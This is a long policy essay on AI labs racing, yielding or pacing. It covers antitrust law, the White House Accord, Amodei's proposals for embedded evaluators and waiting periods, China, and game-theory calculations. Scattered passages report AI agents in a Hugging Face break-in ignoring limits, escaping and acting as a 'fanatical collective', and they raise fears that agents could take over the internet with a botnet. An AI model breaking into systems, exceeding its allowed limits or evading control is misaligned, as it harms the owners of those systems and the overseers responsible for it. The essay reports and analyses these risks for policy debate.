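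In posts quoted by Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he thought, but they believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. A lab that believes this would not trust any rival enough to yield to it.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon did not answer the most important question, which is what people should do. This is a little unfair, since Coxon called for pacing agreements between the major American labs and urged other researchers to demand different conditions. But his resignation did very little to slow Anthropic directly, because a company that size can replace one researcher.

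If Coxon's resignation had a larger effect, it was through what he said. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Four days later, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Business Standard describes the resignation as the latest trigger for the lab heads' change of tone. It cannot have been the main cause, since Pachocki had made a similar argument two days before Coxon resigned, and the summer's break-ins had alarmed everyone. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before Coxon and warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", got much less attention.

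A researcher who resigns also loses influence inside the lab. If the most worried people leave, the lab may become less careful. So resigning makes more sense for someone the public will listen to, or someone whose managers have stopped listening, than for someone who can still delay a dangerous training run.

### Who decides that a rival is safe and close?

The Charter does not say who decides when its clause applies, so in practice OpenAI's directors would have to. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has 11 directors, and *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the restructuring, counts only two who do not also sit on the for-profit's board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now favours a pause, whom OpenAI appointed the day after Coxon resigned. The safety committee can halt a model's release, but the published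 agreements do not let it make the company assist a competitor. In 2025 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it would carry out the clause.

The directors would first have to judge whether the rival was close to AGI. OpenAI has already had trouble with a similar judgment in its agreement with Microsoft, which once tied important terms to the arrival of AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) recounts reports that a 2023 version defined AGI by the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026 the companies stopped making OpenAI's payments depend on technological progress. By September Brockman was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If two companies with good lawyers and a shared interest in a clear answer abandoned an AGI trigger, one that would make one side give up its business is unlikely to work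 better.

Judging whether the rival is safe is at least as hard. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits it lacks a clear plan to control superintelligent AI. The clause requires only that the project be "safety-conscious", and a lab can be aware of a danger without knowing how to prevent it.

A promise to yield also tempts both sides to be dishonest. If A knows that B will quit and lend it computers once A is close to AGI, A gains by claiming to be closer than it is, and B gains by denying that A is close or by finding fault with A's safety work. Outside evaluators could partly solve this by examining A's unreleased models and giving B's board an opinion without revealing A's methods. A would find it much harder to exaggerate to people testing its models than in a press briefing.

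More encouragingly, the prospect of OpenAI's help could give a rival a reason to let evaluators in or share control, so that OpenAI could defend helping it. But this works only if the rival believes OpenAI would keep its word, and the new principles make that harder to believe.

### What investors and the law allow

OpenAI's directors have more legal freedom to yield than most companies' directors. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, directors of the for-profit company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A decision to assist a safer rival could plausibly count as such a question. The nonprofit must approve any sale or merger of the company, and must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

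OpenAI is under financial pressure to carry on rather than yield. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the for-profit's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. When OpenAI restructured, the nonprofit owned about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the nonprofit for favouring speed. It would also make yielding very expensive for the nonprofit, the only body with both the authority and the duty to consider it.

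Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to helping a rival than to leaving the field. An American company can generally stop making a product whenever it likes. But the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal in which B stops competing with A in return for influence over A's safety testing could look like one. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of the two leading labs would be an obvious one to challenge.

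Good intentions may not protect two cooperating labs from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The labs could distinguish their case by showing that they needed to cooperate on specific safety work, but the claim that competing to build AGI is too dangerous closely resembles the argument the Court rejected. They would probably need an exemption from Congress, or at least a clear assurance from the government that it would not sue.

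### If only one lab is left

If every other lab yielded, the last one could delay a model for a year without being overtaken. There would also be only one company to inspect and one set of models to protect from theft. But all the others would have to yield, including those in China. If only OpenAI stopped, Anthropic would still be competing with Google.

A single lab would also have the power that OpenAI's founders feared in 2017. OpenAI promises in its Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", so yielding could fulfil one of its principles but break another. A lone lab would have no competitor to expose a false claim about safety, and employees who objected would have no other frontier lab to move to.

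These dangers matter less if the last lab gives up some control before the others yield. The other labs could insist that outsiders hold a majority on its board, that evaluators can stop a training run, and that no single person can direct its most capable models. They would have to settle these terms while they still had something to offer. The worst case is a single lab that wins by force. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that rivals need to train AI.

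### If nobody can build it safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute think it hardly matters which lab builds superintelligence first. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody should build it with anything like present methods.

They argue that developers do not write an AI's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour once the system had more power. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, yet people went on to invent sweeteners that supply almost none. A superintelligence with goals even slightly unlike ours would have little reason to leave us the resources we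 need to live. Engineers usually learn from failures, but people would not survive the first failure of a system able to overpower them.

If this is right, assisting a careful rival is nearly as bad as racing it, because the careful lab would also fail. Leaving the field is then the only one of the four forms of yielding that makes sense. A lab should stop regardless of what its rivals do, just as a person should refuse to help release a deadly virus even if someone else will probably release it.

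Their confidence depends on the claim that lessons from weaker AI will not carry over to superintelligence. Critics expect developers to see many smaller failures first and learn to prevent them. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports each side, since OpenAI's agents kept to one limit and ignored others. The break-in is a good reason to doubt that present methods are ready for superintelligence, but it doesn't establish that every attempt would kill everyone. A lab that puts the chance of disaster at 99 percent has almost no reason to care who builds AGI, but it would still have reason to care if its estimate were 20 percent.

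Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. They do not expect one lab's closure to save anyone, since the others would continue. But a frontier lab that closed because it believed them would give governments unusually strong evidence that the danger was real. If one researcher's resignation could draw so much attention, a whole lab's closure would draw far more.

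## The case for slowing down together

A lab that is afraid to slow down alone and trusts no rival enough to yield might still slow down if the others did too. The leader would keep its lead, and every lab would have more time to find faults in its AI systems. But no lab can arrange this by itself, and each needs to know that the others are doing what they agreed to. Supporters of a joint slowdown therefore want a limit that covers every frontier lab and that outsiders can check.

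### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) identifies five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety when its competitors might not. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote the paper when all three were affiliated with OpenAI.

To illustrate the conditions with invented numbers, suppose a lab gets 10 if both labs slow down, 4 if both race, 8 if it races alone and 2 if it slows down alone. Let p be the lab's trust in its rival, meaning its estimate of the chance that the rival will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 10p + 2(1 − p) on average and racing 8p + 4(1 − p), so slowing down is better if p is above one half. Improving any of the other four conditions by one point lowers the trust the lab needs to slow down.

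| Condition | Meaning | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The lab expects its rival to cooperate | None | Above 50% |
| Shared upside | Both do well if both cooperate | Both slow down: 10 to 11 | Above 40% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | Slows down alone: 2 to 3 | Above 33% |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains little | Races alone: 8 to 7 | Above 40% |
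| Shared downside | Both do badly if neither cooperates | Both race: 4 to 3 | Above 33% |

If racing alone were worth 11, the lab would race even if it were certain its rival would slow down. Inspectors would then achieve nothing unless someone also punished cheating.

Real labs don't have such numbers, but the conditions help judge the proposals of 2026. Inspection raises trust, a long lead lowers exposure, and penalties reduce the advantage of cheating. Accidents like the Hugging Face break-in make the shared downside easier to believe.

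### The July statement and the September essay

In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). In June Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced labs in several countries to agree, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of that. He told Scientific American that he wasn't even thinking of China, because "Elon Musk would never slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

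*Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July by AI company employees including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, calls for tools to pace AI development, but not yet for a slowdown. It says that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. A researcher who privately wants to slow down is more likely to trust rivals after seeing that they signed too.

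Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic both posted in support of the statement, and that Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that is generally keen on technology, and they warn that slowing AI could delay new cures. They still favour starting now to make a slowdown possible, with measures that would do little harm if the danger proves overblown.

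On September 12, Amodei proposed a slowdown. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Now researchers have models worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

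His plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab would host embedded evaluators, as some banks host government supervisors. Labs in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

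### What the rivals agreed to

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals responded to the essay within nine hours. Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

Altman committed to the most, saying that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators and that AI progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", though still rapid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Hassabis endorsed a direction but didn't promise a particular step. Musk soon qualified his support, adding that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes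 Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding capabilities would help against criminals who misuse a public model, but it would not stop a lab from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the process Amodei wants to slow.

None of the three named a limit or a date. Altman's promise about evaluators matters more than the general agreement because it could let others check later promises.

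President Trump objected the next day, blamin​g the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". On September 14 he called the danger "a hoax" in a phone call to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* notes that Huang also thinks the risks are overblown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, feared that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China.

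David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, objected more sharply, telling the labs to slow down if they were frightened but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He is right that any lab could slow down alone, but it would risk falling behind its rivals. Antitrust law may also require the labs to get the government's permission before agreeing on a common limit.

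### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The chief executives signed for their companies, except that Brockman signed for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they do not break into computer systems.
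2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

None of these layers limits speed. A company could follow all four and still train its next model as fast as its computers allow, provided its controls revealed no problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

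The accord's outside checks are not designed for a mutual speed limit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor asks whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so OpenAI could not learn from a good report on Google whether Google had slowed down. A supporter of pacing can still fairly answer that the accord makes outside checks normal, and that nobody can enforce a speed limit without them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law.

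### A wait before the next model

In his November essay Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

1. Labs must assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test and audit the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
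3. Every frontier lab must accept embedded evaluators.
4. A lab must wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can stop a lab from training or deploying models above a given level of capability if its safety measures have not kept up.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The rod absorbs some neutrons that keep the reaction going, and the wait interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. Safety work would be exempt, as it is from Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

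Congress has not yet passed any such law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. That could slow product launches, but a lab could still use the model internally while waiting for approval. The SAFE AI Act goes further by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside the labs.

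The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. Trump could also veto any of these bills, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes, although the new Democratic majority makes legislation more likely. Amodei proposes that companies set voluntary standards while they wait for a law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

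### What to limit

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when anyone develops AI above a specified capability level. A regulator can't control capability directly, so a rule has to limit something that produces it.

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, since it takes large buildings full of chips. But algorithms improve too. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, a lab under a fixed cap on computing power can do three times as much with the same chips as it could the year before. The regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year just to stop progress. A cap would also affect a lab that used its chips to study safety.

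A rule could instead delay the start of large training runs. An evaluator inside the lab could easily confirm the start date, but the lab can use the delay to run small experiments and plan a better training run, which recovers some of the lost time.

The proposed wait applies to the use of new models in research. If a lab needs four months to build each generation and does nothing else during the wait, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about seven months. If automation cut the building time to a week, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from one week to about fourteen. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when AI is improving itself fastest. A 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, a 90-day wait about four, and Anthropic's 14-day version 26. In practice, the delay would be shorter than in these examples because the lab could keep working with its previous model.

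A lab could also get around the wait fairly easily by taking many small steps, because the wait applies only to a model that is much more capable than the last one. The exemption for safety work is harder to police than it sounds, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. The law would need to define "much more capable" and "safety work", and evaluators would need to watch how staff applied those definitions.

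Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, though he doesn't say where to set them. For example, a lab whose model can break into well-defended networks unaided might have to pass alignment tests before training anything stronger. The delay would then depend on the danger, and a lab with good safety work could go faster. But someone has to measure the capability, and METR found it hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed one threshold, even with access to its private data.

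### Who would check

Nobody can count how often AI improves itself, whereas Cold War rivals could count each other's missile silos by satellite. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The column compares the problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

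The comparison is a good reason to doubt any limit that relies on satellites or press releases, but a weaker reason to doubt one checked by embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They could look up when a model finished training and which projects used it in the next 90 days. Six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as Anthropic employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico.

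The evaluators could keep the lab's methods secret, because its rivals only need to know whether it waited. But OpenAI's evaluators and Anthropic's would need a common standard for what counts as waiting.

Labs still decide how much an evaluator sees. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution calls such auditing "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions whether METR is independent, because it gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Government licensing of evaluators, which Amodei now proposes, would help with both complaints. A licensed evaluator could report to a regulator, and a lab that disliked the report couldn't simply end the arrangement.

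### Why rivals can't just agree

If Altman and Amodei agreed that each would wait 90 days before using a new model in research, they might be breaking the law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a deal, explains that courts condemn some kinds of agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

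A promise to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction of output. The guide suggests that a court would view labs more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research while "independently determining our development timelines", but that arrangement would not include an agreement to slow down.

The labs disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both may be right, because the labs might need an exemption to agree on speed even if they don't need one to talk about safety.

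Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* supports that distinction. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, and pointed to a 2014 policy under which competitors may share technical information about cyber threats. The policy would probably cover a warning from OpenAI to Google about how its agents escaped, but it does not settle whether the two may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. The government has given companies little other guidance. It withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

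*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already said that asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together sets off "all of my alarm bells".

The labs could get around this problem by each adopting a waiting period on its own and hoping the others copy it, but any of them could drop it at any time. Alternatively, Congress could impose the wait on all of them. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, and a law can carry penalties, which would reduce the gain from cheating. Legislation is slower, but it is the better route if the labs are serious about a common limit.

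### How to include China

Berkowitz quotes Amodei's statement that, without China, the democracies' pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have". If they slow down by more than that lead allows, Chinese projects will overtake them. In November he put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese labs kept up their present pace, American labs with an eight-month lead could work at half speed for sixteen months before the lead was gone.

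This is less than Amodei seems to want, because half speed for sixteen months delays American AI by only eight months, and he hopes for an extra year or two. He needs to hold China back, bring it into an agreement, or both. To hold it back, he wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation. To bring it in, he sets out four levels of agreement, in order of difficulty:

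1. Ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models for dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. Limit the overall rate of AI development, or pause it.

Only the last two would limit speed directly. For the third, Amodei points to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Those treaties are evidence that rivals can accept a limit without giving up their security, but a limit on AI would be much harder to verify, since China and America would each have to let foreign inspectors into their labs.

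US officials doubt that China would agree to any slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. The *Global Times* reacted with hostility to Amodei's essay, which gave Bessent's view some support. Amodei answers that the slowdown he proposes need not exceed the American lead. That is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown hands the lead to China, but it depends on knowing the size of the lead and on Chinese labs not speeding up when they see a chance to catch up.

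The New Indian Express argues that Amodei puts too much weight on chip controls and too little on cooperation with China. It describes a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, this pattern ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Yet the September essay gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about accidents. In terms of the five conditions, chip controls lower America's exposure but do nothing to convince China that both countries lose if both race.

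The model is a simplification, and chip controls could still provide more time while China decides. But sharing evidence of accidents is easy and could change what Chinese leaders want. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline the White House had already set up for the two countries to report AI incidents. If a Chinese lab has an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the hotline would let each government learn that the other has the same problem.

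Slowing American labs might also slow foreign ones. *America First* suggests that progress in foreign open models, which anyone can download, depends partly on American progress. If so, American labs could release new capabilities more slowly and keep their lead. But the essay calls this speculation, and Chinese labs also do plenty of original research.

The AI Futures Project at first put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but now thinks it may be good to start with regulation at home. That seems sensible, because America can't ask China to accept inspectors that American labs have not accepted.

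### Who gains from a slower race?

Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules that protect them from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a handful of powerful labs from one country agreeing on how fast the technology should advance. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also worried that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

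Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up a year behind would have no waiting period, so it could catch up a little while the leaders waited. Once it reached the frontier, it would have to follow the same rules, which could be expensive. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Few start-ups could afford that, so a rule that required it would keep them out. The government could avoid this by providing the evaluators itself.

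A joint slowdown would also protect the leading lab. If every lab waits 90 days, the leader stays ahead and is less likely to be overtaken by a reckless rival. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. He allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but argues that the industry should not police itself. This is a stronger argument against the accord than against the November essay, which proposes that Congress do the policing.

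Sacks thinks the labs have a commercial motive for slowing down, because they fear being sued if their products enable a serious cyberattack. If so, they would be reducing their own business risk and presenting it as public spirit. He is probably partly right. A company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid a disaster, and a lab that is spending heavily to keep up would save money if its rivals spent less.

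But Amodei's proposed law does not look like an attempt to escape liability. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a company that obeys an AI law should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care, and that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz, who is no admirer of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with both points. Besides, a company that fears liability has reason to want fewer cyberattacks, as the public does.

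Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. A president could use that power to punish a lab he disliked or exempt one he favoured. Amodei does ask for clear procedures before a regulator can block a model. Courts could enforce those procedures, but a company would lose its lead if its training run stopped for a year while it waited for a ruling.

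## How the choice changes with a lab's beliefs: a worked calculation

People who agree about how AI works can still disagree about whether a lab should lead, race, yield or slow down with the others, because they estimate a few quantities differently. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers. It can't settle what Anthropic or OpenAI should do, but readers who disagree with the answer can look for the number they would change.

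### Setting up the choice

Suppose two labs are trying to build AGI. One of them values its own safe success at 1, its rival's safe success at 1 − w, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If w is 0, the lab doesn't care which of them succeeds. If w is 1, it thinks its rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the same scale and calls w "enmity".

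Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter, so scoring a disaster at 0 doesn't mean the lab is indifferent to it. If w is 0.1, the drop from the lab's own success to a rival's is a tenth of the drop from its own success to a disaster. A lab that comes to think disaster is much worse should therefore lower w. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* instead gives disaster a separate penalty, which can exceed the value of winning, but the effect is the same.

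The lab's chance of being first is q if it holds its pace and Q if it races. If it is first, the chance of disaster is m. If the rival is first, the chance is r. Racing adds a to both of these risks, because the lab tests less and the rival hurries to keep up. The two options are then worth:

- Holding: q(1 − m) + (1 − q)(1 − w)(1 − r)
- Racing: Q(1 − m − a) + (1 − Q)(1 − w)(1 − r − a)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the rule. Racing beats holding when

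(Q − q)[(1 − m) − (1 − w)(1 − r)] > a[Q + (1 − Q)(1 − w)].

The left side is the benefit of racing, which is the extra chance of being first multiplied by how much better the lab expects things to go if it is first. The right side is the expected loss from racing, which is the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the value of what it would destroy.

### A lab that trusts itself more than its rival

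Let w be 0.1, m 0.10 and r 0.20, so the lab thinks its rival is twice as likely to cause a disaster. Racing raises the lab's chance of being first from 0.40 to 0.55 and adds 0.05 to both risks.

Holding scores 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.792. Racing scores 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.771. The lab should hold, even though it thinks it is the safer of the two and racing would raise its chance of winning from 40 to 55 percent. Racing also makes both labs more dangerous, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 16 to 19.5 percent.

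A 10 percent risk is plausible by the standards of people who work on AI. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a higher estimate from a researcher at one lab. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a 15 percent risk from racing, the same risk this lab faces when it races, and cites surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. But those surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from haste, which is what *a* measures.

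The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Belief | Value in the example | Racing beats holding if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of disaster (r) | 0.20 | above about 0.35 |
| How much worse a rival's safe success is (w) | 0.10 | above about 0.25 |
| Chance of being first when racing (Q) | 0.55 | above about 0.67 |
| Risk that racing adds (a) | 0.05 | below about 0.03 |
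| The lab's own chance of disaster (m) | 0.10 | never |

In the last row, holding scores 0.832 and racing 0.826, even though the lab thinks its own AGI would be perfectly safe at its ordinary pace. To justify racing here, a lab that is confident in its own safety work must also think badly enough of the rival or believe that haste does little harm.

Much of the case against racing depends on the rival speeding up too. If racing made only the lab's own system more dangerous, it would score 0.7915, almost the same as holding. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 online post, makes that narrower assumption and derives a similar rule, under which a lab should move resources from safety to speed only if the proportional loss of safety, divided by the proportional gain in its chance of winning, is less than the proportion of value it expects to lose if the rival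 wins.

The same post describes a reckless rival that is likely to win. The lab can raise its own chance to one half, but only by becoming as careless as the rival. If the lab doesn't mind which of them builds AGI safely, it should cut corners only if its chance of winning would otherwise be below one in four, according to a correction in the comments that the post's writer accepted. This threshold doesn't depend on how reckless the rival is, because a more reckless rival is more worth beating, but matching it means giving up more safety, and the two effects cancel out.

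A lab might set w low for a competitor across town and high for a dictatorship. At the extreme, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors who see coming second as infinitely bad will rationally dismantle their safeguards to go faster. The conclusion follows from that premise, but hardly anything is infinitely worse than human extinction, so a lab that reasons this way has probably not compared coming second with extinction.

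### When the rival reacts

So far the calculation has assumed that the rival reacts to racing only by taking more risks. Now suppose the rival itself races. If the first lab races too, its chance of being first stays at 0.40 and the added risk doubles to 0.10. If the first lab holds, suppose its chance falls to 0.25 and each lab's risk rises by only 0.05.

| What happens | Score for the first lab |
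|---|---|
| Both slow down, halving m and r | 0.866 |
| Both hold | 0.792 |
| It races, the rival holds | 0.771 |
| It yields, cutting r to 0.15 | 0.765 |
| It holds, the rival races | 0.719 |
| Both race | 0.698 |

This lab should hold even if it is sure the rival will race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that a country, by contrast, will want to accelerate whenever it believes its rival will. The paper's rule for when to accelerate against a cautious rival has the same form as the one above. The extra chance of being first, multiplied by the advantage of being first, has to exceed the expected harm from the added danger.

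The difference arises because the RAND researchers' model assumes that everyone faces the full danger as soon as one country accelerates, so a second country adds none by joining in. The example above assumes that each lab that races adds to the danger. That seems more realistic for labs, because a lab that holds its pace may still finish first, and its testing would then matter a great deal. But the RAND researchers are right if a single careless lab is enough to ruin everything, no matter who finishes first.

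Whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma also depends on their beliefs. If w is 0.5, racing is better for the lab whether the rival holds (0.636 against 0.600) or races (0.530 against 0.494), yet the lab would prefer both holding (0.600) to both racing (0.530). These preferences make it a prisoner's dilemma, which it isn't if w is 0.1. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar point with a model in which the labs can also agree to build nothing. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dilemma disappears once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent, because each side would then keep to an agreement if it were sure the other would. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

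### Slowing down, leading by example and stepping aside

A joint slowdown has the best score in the table because it halves both risks without changing who is likely to win. Some lab heads have said they would prefer it. When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis replied, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard.

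An agreement to slow down may not need much enforcement if rivals share the beliefs in the example. Once both risks are halved, cheating is worthwhile only if it raises the lab's chance of being first from 40 percent to about 75 percent. Small violations would leave the cheater worse off by its own values, so inspectors could concentrate on large ones, such as a secret training run. A lab that minds losing much more would cheat for a smaller increase in its chance of being first.

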